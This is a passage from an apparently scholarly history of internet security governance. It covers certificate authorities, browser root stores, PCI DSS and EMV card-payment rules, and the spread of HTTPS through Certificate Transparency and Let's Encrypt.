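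Utah's law also had fewer close copies than Mueller suggests. Mueller lists Washington, Florida and California as states that passed laws based on it. But *Misplaced Priorities* describes California's law as different and narrower, and says Florida's followed neither Utah's nor California's. Of the bills it identifies as modelled on Utah's, only Washington's and Hawaii's still resembled Utah's law when they passed. In *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, Melling defended Washington's approach by arguing that such laws could set default rules that companies were free to replace by contract.

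Federal plans were more intrusive. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government could obtain when it wanted to read a message, an arrangement called key escrow. In May 1996 a draft paper from the White House budget office linked key escrow to certificates by proposing standards for CAs that would also secure lawful government access to encrypted messages. A British proposal would have required regulated CAs to check that a copy of each user's key was in escrow. If every user has to go to a CA, the CA is a convenient place to enforce such a rule.

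Biddle (1997), in *Legislating Market Winners*, argued that legislators kept proposing signature laws partly because the resulting system suited supporters of key escrow. That may be right about their motives, but Utah's law restricted access to keys. It made a private key the personal property of its holder, and a CA that stored one could use it only with the holder's express permission. The federal paper is stronger evidence for the connection with key escrow. Mueller adds that the public campaign against Clipper limited the part government could play in certificates, so officials may have lost some influence by trying to gain access to keys.

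### Netscape and VeriSign

Online shops needed encryption before any of these plans was ready. Netscape set out in 1994 to build a business on the web browser, and few people would type a card number into a page that eavesdroppers could read. In 1995 the company equipped its software with Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. A shop needed a certificate to use SSL, but as soon as it had one it could take card orders more safely, even if no other shop had a certificate.

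RSA Data Security spun off VeriSign to sell these certificates. VeriSign was incorporated in Delaware on 12 April 1995, according to its annual report. Utah's governor had signed the Digital Signature Act a month earlier. That September, Netscape released Navigator 2 with a set of root certificates already installed, so users didn't have to choose a CA or even know that CAs existed. Mueller names five of the certificates, two belonging to RSA and one each to CommerceNet, AT&T and MCI Mail.

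VeriSign also offered certificates to individuals, graded by how much checking it did. By Froomkin's account, the lowest grade confirmed only that a name or email address was unique. The next required a third party to confirm the applicant's name and address, and the one above that could require an in-person visit. VeriSign also planned a top grade that it would issue only after a thorough investigation.

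VeriSign posted a notice on its website saying that anyone who checked a certificate, customer or not, accepted the terms of its click-through contract. FindLaw doubts that this bound people who had never dealt with VeriSign. The doubt seems reasonable, since a shopper whose browser checks a certificate never sees the notice. The contract therefore left open who would pay when a shopper relied on a bad certificate.

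Companies adopted X.509 because it was available, but left out the national directory it was designed for. In the autumn of 1995, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes internet standards, formed a group to stop them from using the format in incompatible ways. The group's 1999 profile, RFC 2459, specified how internet software should use version 3 of X.509. It dropped the directory's naming scheme and the structural distinctions between kinds of CA, so a government agency had the same standing as a company. It also let each organisation or software maker choose the roots from which its checks would start. Since most people keep the settings that come with their software, browser makers largely made this choice for them.

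State legislators and Netscape were also solving different problems. Signature laws were meant to let strangers sign contracts online. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, concluded that the number of contracts formed this way on the open internet was trivially small, and possibly zero. SSL, which Winn calls one of the technology's great commercial successes, doesn't require the user to sign anything. Winn cites a report that VeriSign had installed more than 25,000 server certificates at financial institutions since 1998, but only about 345 client certificates, which identify the user instead of the website. A bank could protect its customers' connections with a few certificates of its own and still identify them by password. Utah's law failed partly because few people wanted what it offered, regardless of who ran the certificate system.

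By the end of 2000, VeriSign had sold over 485,000 website certificates. Fewer would have been in use at any one time, because certificates expire and their owners renew them. Mueller also reports that VeriSign managed more than 3 million SSL certificates in 2006, which is hard to reconcile with Ozment and Schechter's count of fewer than 300,000 server certificates that year. The two figures probably cover different things, and neither is a reliable measure of how many websites used encryption. VeriSign sold the business to the security company Symantec in August 2010 for $1.28 billion.

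### How a browser checks a chain

A CA normally keeps its root key for rare uses and signs everyday certificates with the key of an intermediate CA, so a typical chain has three certificates. A thief who steals the intermediate key can do great damage, but the CA can use the root key to certify a replacement.

| Certificate | What it contains | Whose key signed it | How the browser gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
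| Site | The shop's domain name and public key | The intermediate CA's | The site sends it |
| Intermediate | The intermediate CA's name and public key | The root CA's | The site usually sends it too |
| Root | The root CA's name and public key | Its own | It comes with the browser or operating system |

The check works up from the site:

1. The browser confirms that the site certificate names the domain the user asked for and has not expired.
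2. It takes the public key from the intermediate certificate and uses it to check the signature on the site certificate.
3. It confirms that the intermediate certificate is in date and allows its holder to issue certificates. Without this rule, any shop with a certificate could sign one for its competitor.
4. It uses the root's public key to check the signature on the intermediate certificate.
5. It looks for the root in its root store. If the root is there, the connection goes ahead. If it isn't, the browser warns the user or refuses to connect.

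The browser may also check whether the CA has cancelled any of the certificates early. Some chains have more links. Mueller cites a 2017–2018 study of over two million home internet users, in which 73% of valid chains had three steps and 22% had four.

A forger can produce a chain in which every name, date and signature is correct, because anyone can generate a key, call it a root and sign a certificate with it. The forgery fails only because the invented root is missing from the root store. The store's owner therefore decides which roots are trusted. If a browser maker deletes a root, every site whose only chain leads to it fails the check once users update their software, even though the signatures are still mathematically valid. The CA has no technical means of restoring its root. Users can edit the store themselves, but few are likely to know it exists.

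### The weakest root

Browsers treated every root on the list alike. Even if a bank bought its certificates from a very careful CA, browsers would accept a certificate for the bank's domain from any other CA on the list, so an attacker needed to fool or break into only one of them.

In a 2002 article that Mueller quotes, the computer scientist Peter Gutmann called this "implicit cross-certification". The MITRE study had rejected cross-certification for the American system because it made it unclear whose policies applied. Browser makers in effect gave their users the same arrangement across every CA in the store, without negotiation between the CAs. Gutmann found that many of the trusted CAs were unknown. Some used root keys of only 512 bits, or keys meant to last 40 years. Others had gone out of business, and their keys had passed to new owners.

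Suppose each root CA has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure among n roots is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five roots and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, and real failures may share causes, but adding a CA to the list adds risk for every site, including sites that never deal with it. In aviation, by contrast, a country with poor inspectors mainly endangers people who fly on its airlines or live under their flight paths.

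Commercial incentives didn't help. *PKI considered harmful* quotes the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who said in 2000: "A commercial CA protects you from anyone whose money it refuses to take." Large CAs made mistakes too. eWeek's *In Web We Trust* reported that in March 2001 VeriSign discovered it had issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to an impostor. VeriSign's chief executive said they were the only two it had ever issued improperly. Outsiders could do little to check this, because CAs did not yet have to publish the certificates they issued.

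Market concentration also limited the browser makers' power. *The News, at My Site and Elsewhere* repeats a claim from an online antitrust discussion that two providers held 95% of the certificate market in February 2000. The figure is secondhand, but if it is roughly right, removing either company's roots might have cut a browser's users off from a large share of secure sites. Small CAs were easier to remove, but each could vouch for as many domains as VeriSign. Browser makers and CAs tightened the rules substantially only in response to the 2011 break-in at the Dutch CA DigiNotar.

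### What governments supplied

Mueller is right that no government gained the power to decide which CAs browsers trust. None of the five roots named from Netscape's first list belonged to a government, and VeriSign's prospectus lists government agencies among the buyers of its website certificates. But Mueller's history also records that governments supplied much of what Netscape and VeriSign used.

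The certificate format came from a treaty organisation. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as the most notable surviving part of OSI, the state-backed family of network standards that lost to TCP/IP. Public money also paid for much of the underlying research. The US Department of Defense funded the early internet, and the National Science Foundation supported the work behind the RSA algorithm. The US government later funded research on certificates for domain names and internet routing, again without trying to run the resulting systems. The government also granted the patent on the RSA algorithm, which lasted until 2000 and helped give RSA and its spin-off their head start.

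Liberalisation probably mattered more to who ended up in control. X.509's designers had expected each country's telephone monopoly to assign names and issue certificates. By 1996, governments were privatising those monopolies and opening their markets to competitors, so Netscape didn't have to defeat a national CA in each country. Mueller accepts that liberalisation was one cause of the outcome. "Bypassed" therefore describes the ITU's design better than it describes governments in general, which had given up some of the control themselves.

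Export controls are the clearest case of a state keeping its power over web security. To comply with American law, Netscape made one version of its browser with 128-bit keys for the United States and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Trying every possible 40-bit key took about two days at the time. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as long. A shopper in Paris could rely on a valid certificate to confirm that they had reached the right site, but their connection was still weakly encrypted. The US government had no say over Netscape's list of trusted CAs, but it limited how strongly the browser could encrypt foreign users' connections.

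The US government kept its legal power over the companies involved. Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and, since 2022, Google run the main root stores. Mueller calls these organisations transnational, and their users are spread across many countries, but all four are based in the United States and have to obey its laws.

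## Card payments since 1994: security spread by contract and liability

Browser makers' only real penalty for a careless certificate authority was to remove it. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also have smaller penalties. Because every participating bank and shop has signed a contract, the networks can fine a bank, raise what a shop pays on each sale, or decide who bears the loss from a forged card. They have used these powers to spread two security systems. PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, tells businesses how to protect the card numbers they handle. EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, puts a chip in the card so that criminals can do less with a stolen number.

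### The chain of contracts

*Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (Hamilton, 2018), a US appeals court opinion, describes how a card payment works. The customer has a card from an issuing bank, and the shop has an account with an acquiring bank. When the customer pays, the shop sends the card details to the acquiring bank, usually through a processing company, and the acquiring bank sends them over the card network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank approves the payment within seconds and pays the acquiring bank, which passes the money to the shop minus fees.

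Contracts cover every link in this chain, but the shop and the customer's bank usually have no contract with each other. The network also works through the banks. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* makes the acquiring bank responsible for the security of the shops it serves. The bank must pay any penalty itself, and it may not tell a shop that Visa imposed the penalty on the shop. To protect itself, the bank writes the same security duties into its contract with the shop.

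Visa's rules can bind a shop through contracts, even in a country that has no law on card data. To process Visa payments, the shop's bank accepts Visa's rules and makes the shop accept them too. A local court can enforce the result as an ordinary contract. The shop can refuse only by giving up cards. Mintz's *What Have Merchants Gained* (2016) notes that it would then probably lose customers who prefer cards, and that people tend to spend more when paying by card. The same contracts let Visa and Mastercard suspend a whole country, as they did with Russia in 2022.

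### Rules for protecting card numbers

The networks at first ran separate security programmes, so a shop that took several brands of card could face several sets of rules. In 2004 they agreed on a common standard, PCI DSS, and in September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to maintain it. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), common rules and audit procedures would reduce the cost of compliance. The council also certifies outside assessors, but it does not impose penalties. Each network enforces the standard through its own contracts.

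The standard has twelve broad requirements, including firewalls, encryption, access controls and regular testing. They apply to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data, but how a merchant proves compliance depends on its size. Digital Transactions reported in 2007 that Visa's Level 1 merchants handled at least six million Visa transactions a year and Level 2 merchants at least one million. According to DECTA's *How Visa and Mastercard Ensure Compliance for Acquirers and Issuers*, a large merchant needs a full report from an outside assessor, while smaller ones can fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The questionnaire is cheap, but the acquiring bank has to rely on the merchant's own answers.

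Adoption was slow at first. In July 2007, Visa counted only 40% of Level 1 merchants and a third of Level 2 merchants as having shown that they complied. Visa had by then threatened fines and a higher rate of interchange, the fee that the acquiring bank pays the issuing bank on each sale and passes on to the merchant. A higher rate is an effective penalty because its cost grows with sales. A hypothetical increase of 0.1 percentage points would cost a merchant with $500 million in annual card sales $500,000 a year.

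Banks may also pass fines on to their merchants, according to *Visa PCI Enforcement Rules in 2015*, a blog post by SecurityMetrics, which sells assessments. The post says that Visa could fine a bank more than $200,000 if its merchants repeatedly fail to supply their documents.

In the case before Hamilton's court, hackers had stolen card data from 79 of the 100 stores of Schnucks, an American grocery chain, between December 2012 and March 2013, putting about 2.4 million cards at risk. The card networks charged just over $1.5 million, which Schnucks split with its processor and its bank. The banks that had issued the cards estimated their losses in the tens of millions of dollars and sued Schnucks for the rest. The court ruled against them, predicting that the relevant state courts would limit them to the remedies in the contracts they had joined. The banks' estimate may be high, but if it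 is even roughly right, Schnucks paid for only a small part of the damage.

A contract can at least be changed quickly. The council published version 4 of the standard in March 2022, with 64 new requirements. Thirteen applied immediately to anyone assessed under the new version, and the other 51 took effect as scheduled on 31 March 2025. Sutcliffe (2023), in *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, had told businesses that the dates would not move.

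Some of the 2025 requirements deal with an attack that encryption can't stop. Payment pages often load small programs, called scripts, from other companies. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) explains that an attacker who alters one can copy the card number as the customer types it, before the browser encrypts it. Online shops must now keep a list of authorised scripts and watch for tampering. The PCI Security Standards Council acknowledged on its *Coffee with the Council Podcast* that businesses had asked for more help with these rules, and it revised one of the questionnaires.

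### Passing the assessment and staying compliant

Most published compliance figures come from Verizon, which runs one of the industry's largest assessment businesses, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. Verizon counts the organisations that have every required control in place at an interim check, some months before the annual assessment. Nearly all the organisations in its 2024 report had passed an earlier assessment. The figures for 2012 to 2014 come from eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) and Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment*.

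| Year | Fully compliant | Year | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% | 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2013 | 11.1% | 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2014 | 20% | 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 2023 | 14.3% |

These figures make compliance look worse than it is, because an organisation fails if it lacks a single control. In 2023 the average organisation lacked only 4.5% of the controls it needed. The fall from 32.4% in 2022 to 14.3% in 2023 may also mean little, because the samples were probably small. The percentages Verizon published fit samples of about 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023, which would mean that eleven companies passed in the first year and nine in the second. American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* counted 334 assessment reports behind the 2019 figure. Verizon attributes the thinner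 data in 2021 and 2022 to the pandemic, and part of the 2023 result to the work of moving to version 4.

Compliance varied widely by requirement. In 2023, 90.5% of organisations fully met the rule on encrypting card data in transit, the best result for any requirement. Only 47.6% met the rule on regular security testing, which has come last almost every year since 2014. Encryption mostly keeps working once somebody has set it up, while people have to keep repeating security tests.

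Two of the largest card thefts hit companies that had passed security assessments. Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, passed its assessment in April 2008 and announced in January 2009 that intruders had got into its systems. The intruders took roughly 130 million card numbers. Target's chief executive said that assessors had certified the retailer in September 2013. Two months later, attackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its tills.

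After the Heartland theft, Visa removed the company from its list of compliant providers and maintained that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon made the same claim in 2015 about all the breaches it had studied. These claims are weaker evidence for the standard than they sound, because Verizon's own figures for the previous year show 80% of organisations failing the interim check. Even if compliance gave no protection, there would be about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that five breached companies picked at random had all been failing. Investigators who know that a breach happened also have good reason to look harder for a missing control than an annual assessor does.

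The claim also matters financially, because Visa may waive its penalties if a forensic investigation finds no sign of non-compliance before or during the breach. Passing an assessment therefore does not guarantee a merchant protection if the assessor overlooked something.

The assessor risks much less. The company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, so a strict one may lose the client next year. The council can withdraw an assessor's approval, but the contracts between networks, banks and shops don't make assessors pay for stolen cards. Two banks sued the security firm they believed had assessed Target, but soon dropped the case. Even when the assessor is honest, an assessment proves only that the company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the sample of sites and systems checked, according to a Verizon report quoted by Digital Transactions.

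### Chips and the liability shift

PCI DSS tries to keep card numbers secret. Chips make the secret matter less. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so anyone who copies the data can make a working card. Europay, Mastercard and Visa began writing a common specification for chip cards in 1994, so that a card from one country would work in a terminal in another. With a chip card, a payment works like this:

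1. The terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number.
2. The chip combines them with a running count of its payments and a secret key that never leaves the chip, and produces a short code.
3. The issuing bank, which can derive the same key, computes the code for itself and compares the two.

A thief who records the code can't reuse it, because the next payment has a different count and a different random number.

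Chips posed the problem of moving first. A chip card is no safer than a stripe in a shop without a chip terminal, and the terminal is no use until customers have chip cards. The networks dealt with this by changing who paid for counterfeits. In Europe the change came mostly in 2005 and 2006, in parts of Asia and the Pacific from 2006, and in Canada in 2011, though dates differed between networks. American networks announced theirs in 2011 and 2012, and it took effect on 1 October 2015. Petrol stations got at least five more years for their pumps. The Kansas City Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, sets out the American rule, which comes to this:

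| Customer's card | Shop's terminal | Who bore the counterfeit loss before | Who bears it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |
| Stripe only | Chip | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | Issuing bank | Shop |
| Chip | Chip | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |

Only one line changes. To see why it matters, suppose criminals spend $5,000 a year at a shop using counterfeit copies of chip cards, and a $2,000 terminal would stop them.

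| | Shop's first-year cost without the terminal | Shop's first-year cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | $0 | $2,000 |
| After the shift | $5,000 | $2,000 |

Before the shift, the terminal would save $3,000 overall in its first year, but the shop would pay for it and the bank would get the savings, so the shop keeps its old terminal. After the shift, the new terminal pays for itself in less than five months for the shop. The amount of fraud and the price of the terminal have not changed, but the penalty p for lacking the standard in the adoption model has risen from zero to $5,000.

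The shop's incentive to upgrade depends on how many of its customers carry chip cards. If criminals copy as many stripe-only cards as chip cards, the shop is liable for only $2,500, and the terminal takes nearly ten months to pay for itself. But the issuing bank doesn't have to wait for anyone, because each chip card it sends out moves potential losses to the shops that haven't upgraded and gives them a reason to follow. Shops that see little fraud have less reason to upgrade. A café that loses $200 a year to counterfeits would need ten years to recover the cost of a terminal.

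The American numbers broadly fit this. According to Visa (2016), Visa chip cards in the country rose from 195 million to 400 million in the year to November 2016, and merchant locations accepting chips rose from 690,000 to 1.75 million. ICBA's *Visa EMV Shift Crushing Counterfeit Fraud* (2018), citing Visa, reports that 3.1 million locations, or 67% of storefronts, accepted chips by September 2018. A third of storefronts had still not upgraded after three years of liability, and some of them may have made the same calculation as the café.

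The United States moved to chip cards about ten years after much of Europe, partly because its phone lines were cheap and reliable, so a shop could check each payment with the issuing bank on the spot. In countries where such calls cost more, a chip that could approve small payments by itself had an extra advantage. The United States also had thousands of banks and millions of shops to coordinate, and nobody ordered them to switch. In other countries, according to the Kansas City Fed, governments often drove the change. The Atlanta Fed's *We're Number 1! But Why?* (2020) reports that the American rate of in-person card fraud was more than three times that of Australia, France or Britain in 2012, 2015 and 2016, and gives the small share of chip payments as one cause.

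### What happened to fraud

Visa's own figures are the most favorable. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by 45% between August 2015 and August 2016 at merchants that had completed the upgrade, and later by 82% at chip-enabled merchants. But these figures leave out merchants that did not upgrade, where criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes.

A national survey by the Federal Reserve (2018) found a smaller drop in counterfeit fraud, from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016, or 13%. Only 26% of in-person spending used a chip by then, so a small effect is not surprising. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, found that all in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion over the same year. Total card fraud still rose, because remote fraud, mostly online, grew from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

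Over a longer period, the results are less encouraging, at least for debit cards. The Kansas City Fed calculates that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person debit spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back at 9.1 cents in 2021. On the smaller networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally ask for a PIN, it fell from 3.2 cents to 1.7. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi 2026) reports 2023 rates of 8.0 and 2.2 cents, respectively. In France and Australia, the rate was about 0.1 cents in 2021.

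A likely reason is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal falls back on the stripe. American banks also mostly left out the PIN. Fraud with lost or stolen cards, which a chip alone does not stop, roughly tripled between 2015 and 2021 on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's.

The shift did move the losses. By 2021 merchants on those networks bore 7.9 cents of in-person fraud per $100 and issuing banks 4.3 cents. Cardholders' share also rose, to 2.5 cents, although the rules protecting them had not changed. The Kansas City Fed has no firm explanation for that increase.

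Chips drove criminals online in many countries that switched in the 2000s, but this seems to have happened less in the United States. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) finds that the online fraud rate for debit cards on the larger networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift, and rose more slowly in the two years after. Online debit spending on those networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, so the dollar losses would have grown anyway. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still easy.

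Online payments have their own liability shift. The merchant usually bears the loss from fraud, but the issuing bank bears it if the merchant uses 3D Secure, which asks the customer for a one-time password or similar proof. Merchants in Britain, Australia and the EU use it widely, and American merchants much less. Moving a loss changes behaviour only when the loss is bigger than the cost of avoiding it, and for many American shops the sales lost to an extra checkout step probably cost more than the fraud.

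### Who sets the costs

Merchants object that they pay for rules the networks write. Shops buy the terminals, pay the assessors and, since 2015, have borne more of the fraud losses, while issuing banks still collect interchange on every sale. In 2016 a Florida supermarket company sued the American networks, alleging that they had coordinated the liability shift and that merchants who had bought terminals were paying for fraud while waiting for the networks' certification. Retailers have also complained that banks' procedures for disputed payments made them keep card numbers that PCI DSS then required them to protect.

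The networks reply that one standard is cheaper to follow than five. Visa also excuses eligible merchants from proving PCI DSS compliance if at least 75% of their transactions come through chip terminals or approved encryption systems. Visa's *One Year Anniversary of U.S. Chip Card Launch Marks Significant Progress* reported lower counterfeit fraud at shops that upgraded. Banks also paid to issue hundreds of millions of new cards. These points are reasonable, and the standard probably does save merchants from duplicate audits, but they don't explain why the networks should decide how to divide the costs. Merchants can comment on drafts of PCI DSS and elect members of an advisory board, but the card brands founded the council, and they still enforce the standard.

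### Where the law came in

The contracts also depend on law. US federal law limits what a cardholder can lose to fraud, and the networks' rules lower that limit to zero for customers who report promptly. If banks could leave the loss with their customers, they would have much less reason to pay for chips or press shops about security.

A few American states wrote parts of the private standard into law. Minnesota passed a law in 2007 that barred businesses from keeping certain card data after a sale and let banks recover their costs after a breach. Nevada went furthest. From 2010, it required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, which gave the council's future revisions legal force in advance. Washington made large businesses and processors that failed to take reasonable care liable for the cost of replacing cards, but exempted those that had passed a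 PCI DSS assessment within the past year. Passing an assessment therefore had a legal value that it did not have under Visa's rules. By then, PCI DSS already bound merchants in all three states by contract.

European law did more to change behaviour. EU rules now require a second proof of identity for many online card payments, so European shops had to adopt something like 3D Secure even if it reduced their sales. According to Hayashi's figures, online card fraud in the European Economic Area was 10.3 cents per $100 in 2023, below the American debit rates. The two markets differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the law.

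### Encryption for the checkout page

PCI DSS requires businesses to encrypt card data sent over open networks, and the card brands already required this of online merchants before 2004. Payment pages were the first part of the web where encryption became normal. Bucknall and colleagues report that for years HTTPS was used for little besides financial transactions.

It is hard to say how much of this the rules achieved by themselves, because nervous customers had already given shops a reason to encrypt. The rules probably mattered most for shops that would otherwise have taken the risk of not encrypting, and later for getting websites to replace old encryption. The 2016 version of PCI DSS included guidance on moving from Netscape's SSL to its more secure successor, TLS.

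But the rules covered only card data. A shop could encrypt only its checkout page, and many did. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default. A free news site or a personal blog took no card payments, so no card network could penalise it.

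## Web encryption since 2011: from a minority of sites to the default

The software for encrypting the whole web existed long before most sites used it. The IETF published a standard for HTTPS in 2000, but site owners mostly ignored it outside checkout pages. In February 2017, 44 of 100 leading websites outside Google sent visitors to an encrypted version by default, as did 10% of the top million sites, according to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues). *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025, Chrome was loading between about 97% and more than 99% of pages on public websites over HTTPS, depending on the operating system.

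### Why most sites did not bother

An ordinary site gained little from HTTPS. Encryption protected its visitors from eavesdropping and tampering, but someone reading recipes in 2005 probably never noticed the difference. Even banks did not encrypt every page. jefftk's *History of HTTPS Usage* quotes a notice in which Bank of America explained that it left its home page unencrypted to make it load faster, and encrypted only the sign-in. An attacker who could alter the home page in transit could therefore redirect a customer's password.

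In 2015, a one-year certificate from the five largest CAs cost $178 on average, according to *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built the free CA of that name. A certificate covering all of a domain's subdomains averaged $766. The site owner also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, wait for the CA and edit the server's settings. Installation alone often took an administrator more than an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated every year or so. A 2013 study cited in the paper found that about 13% of certificates on HTTPS servers were so badly set up that some visitors couldn't reach the site. Owners also let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse before renewing them.

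Sites that carried advertising had to wait for other companies too. Browsers refuse to run scripts from unencrypted sources on an encrypted page, and the Washington Post's home page made 262 requests to 41 different origins when Felt and colleagues looked at it. A few slow suppliers could hold up a site that wanted to switch. For example, if a hypothetical newspaper depended on 40 outside suppliers, each with an independent 90% chance of supporting HTTPS, the chance that all 40 did would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

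### DigiNotar and the baseline rules

In July 2011 an intruder, whom Mueller describes as an Iranian hacker, broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered every google.com address. Somebody used that certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran. Most of their browsers accepted it because DigiNotar was in their root stores. Chrome showed a warning because it contained a list of the CAs allowed to vouch for Google's own sites, and in late August a user in Iran asked about it on a Google forum. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month without telling the browser makers.

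The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar for its own websites and had to find replacements quickly.

Many people called for governments to step in, but by Mueller's account the industry moved faster. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, issued tighter Baseline Requirements. These specified how a CA must check who controls a domain and set minimum key lengths that ruled out the 512-bit keys Gutmann had complained about in 2002. The forum has no power to punish violations, so the browser makers enforced the rules by making compliance a condition of staying in their root stores. It was still hard to find out when a CA had broken the rules, which in DigiNotar's case had taken a good deal of luck.

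### Surveillance disclosures and public logs

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, describing the mass collection of internet traffic. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and Moura, 2016) describes an "encryption rush" across the industry in response. The size of that response is hard to measure. On one network link in Japan, HTTPS grew from around 20% of web traffic in January 2014 to around 40% in January 2017. But Felt and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the number of top-million sites serving certificates rose by 23% between 2012 and 2013, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. The disclosures gave large companies a reason to encrypt, but they didn't lower the price of a certificate for everyone else.

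Google introduced Certificate Transparency the same year to make false certificates visible. It uses public logs that are append-only, so an operator can add certificates but can't change or delete old ones unnoticed. The logs use the same kind of short fingerprint as digital signatures. In a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, the software computes a fingerprint of each, combines the first two into a fingerprint AB and the last two into CD, and then combines AB and CD into a top fingerprint, which the operator signs and publishes. Changing one character of certificate A would change its fingerprint, and therefore also AB and the top fingerprint.

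To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only the fingerprints of D and AB. The person checking computes C's fingerprint, combines it with the other two and compares the result with the published top. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

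A false certificate comes to light like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA submits it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The CA includes the timestamps in the certificate. Chrome has required them for new certificates since April 2018.
4. Domain owners and researchers run software that reads the new entries. If a bank finds a certificate for its domain that it never ordered, it can ask the CA to cancel it and report the CA to the browser makers.

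An intruder at a CA must now either publish the false certificate in a public log or present one that Chrome rejects. The log doesn't stop the CA from issuing the certificate. It helps expose the attack only if somebody checks it, and the attacker may have hours to use the certificate before anybody notices.

*Mission Accomplished?* (Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues, 2017) lists Certificate Transparency among several defences that engineers added after break-ins at certificate authorities (CAs). Another was key pinning, which let site owners limit the keys browsers would accept for their domains. Owners who lost those keys could lock visitors out of their sites, and in February 2017 only 0.5% of the top million sites used key pinning. Browsers later dropped it. Certificate Transparency required almost no work from site owners, because a couple of hundred CAs did it for them.

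### The federal mandate

In June 2015, the White House ordered federal websites to use HTTPS. 18F (2017), the government's in-house software team, reported that the executive branch's .gov domains using HTTPS had since grown from a clear minority to a clear majority, and that the government had overtaken the private sector.

This is some of the clearest evidence for any of the changes, because the rule had a date and covered a defined group of sites. But 18F was part of the government it was measuring, and federal domains are a tiny part of the web. The mandate also wasn't the only factor, since 18F urged agencies to close the remaining gaps with inexpensive and free certificates, which had only recently become easy to get.

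### Free, automatic certificates

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. A program on the web server requests a certificate from Let's Encrypt, completes the domain check, installs the certificate and repeats the process before the certificate expires, with no manual work by the site's operator or Let's Encrypt staff.

The low price and the automation depended on each other. The nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time staff in May 2019, so it could not have checked applicants by hand. A hosting company with millions of customers would have found automation much less useful if it had to pay for each certificate. Let's Encrypt also limited its certificates to 90 days, partly to encourage automation, since few people would want to renew one by hand every quarter.

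A new CA normally has to wait for browser makers to accept its root and for users to update their software. Aas and colleagues considered buying an existing root, at an estimated $1 million to $8 million, but persuaded IdenTrust, a CA that browsers already trusted, to sign a certificate for their own CA, Let's Encrypt. Its certificates therefore worked in nearly every browser from the start. Its own root did not get into all the major root stores until August 2018. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and had more valid certificates in use than all other CAs combined.

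Much of the spread of HTTPS came through hosting companies. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, scanned the top million sites in August 2017 and found that 60% of the 10,000 most popular supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest. A site's age and server software were almost no help in predicting whether it supported HTTPS, but its host was a much better predictor. Among the less popular sites, 81% of those on Cloudflare, which turned on HTTPS automatically for free, supported it. The figure was 24% on GoDaddy, which charged extra for it, and 25% for sites that ran their own servers.

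People who already care about security may choose Cloudflare, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the default. Still, small-site owners who have never thought about encryption will usually keep whatever their host provides.

### Browser warnings

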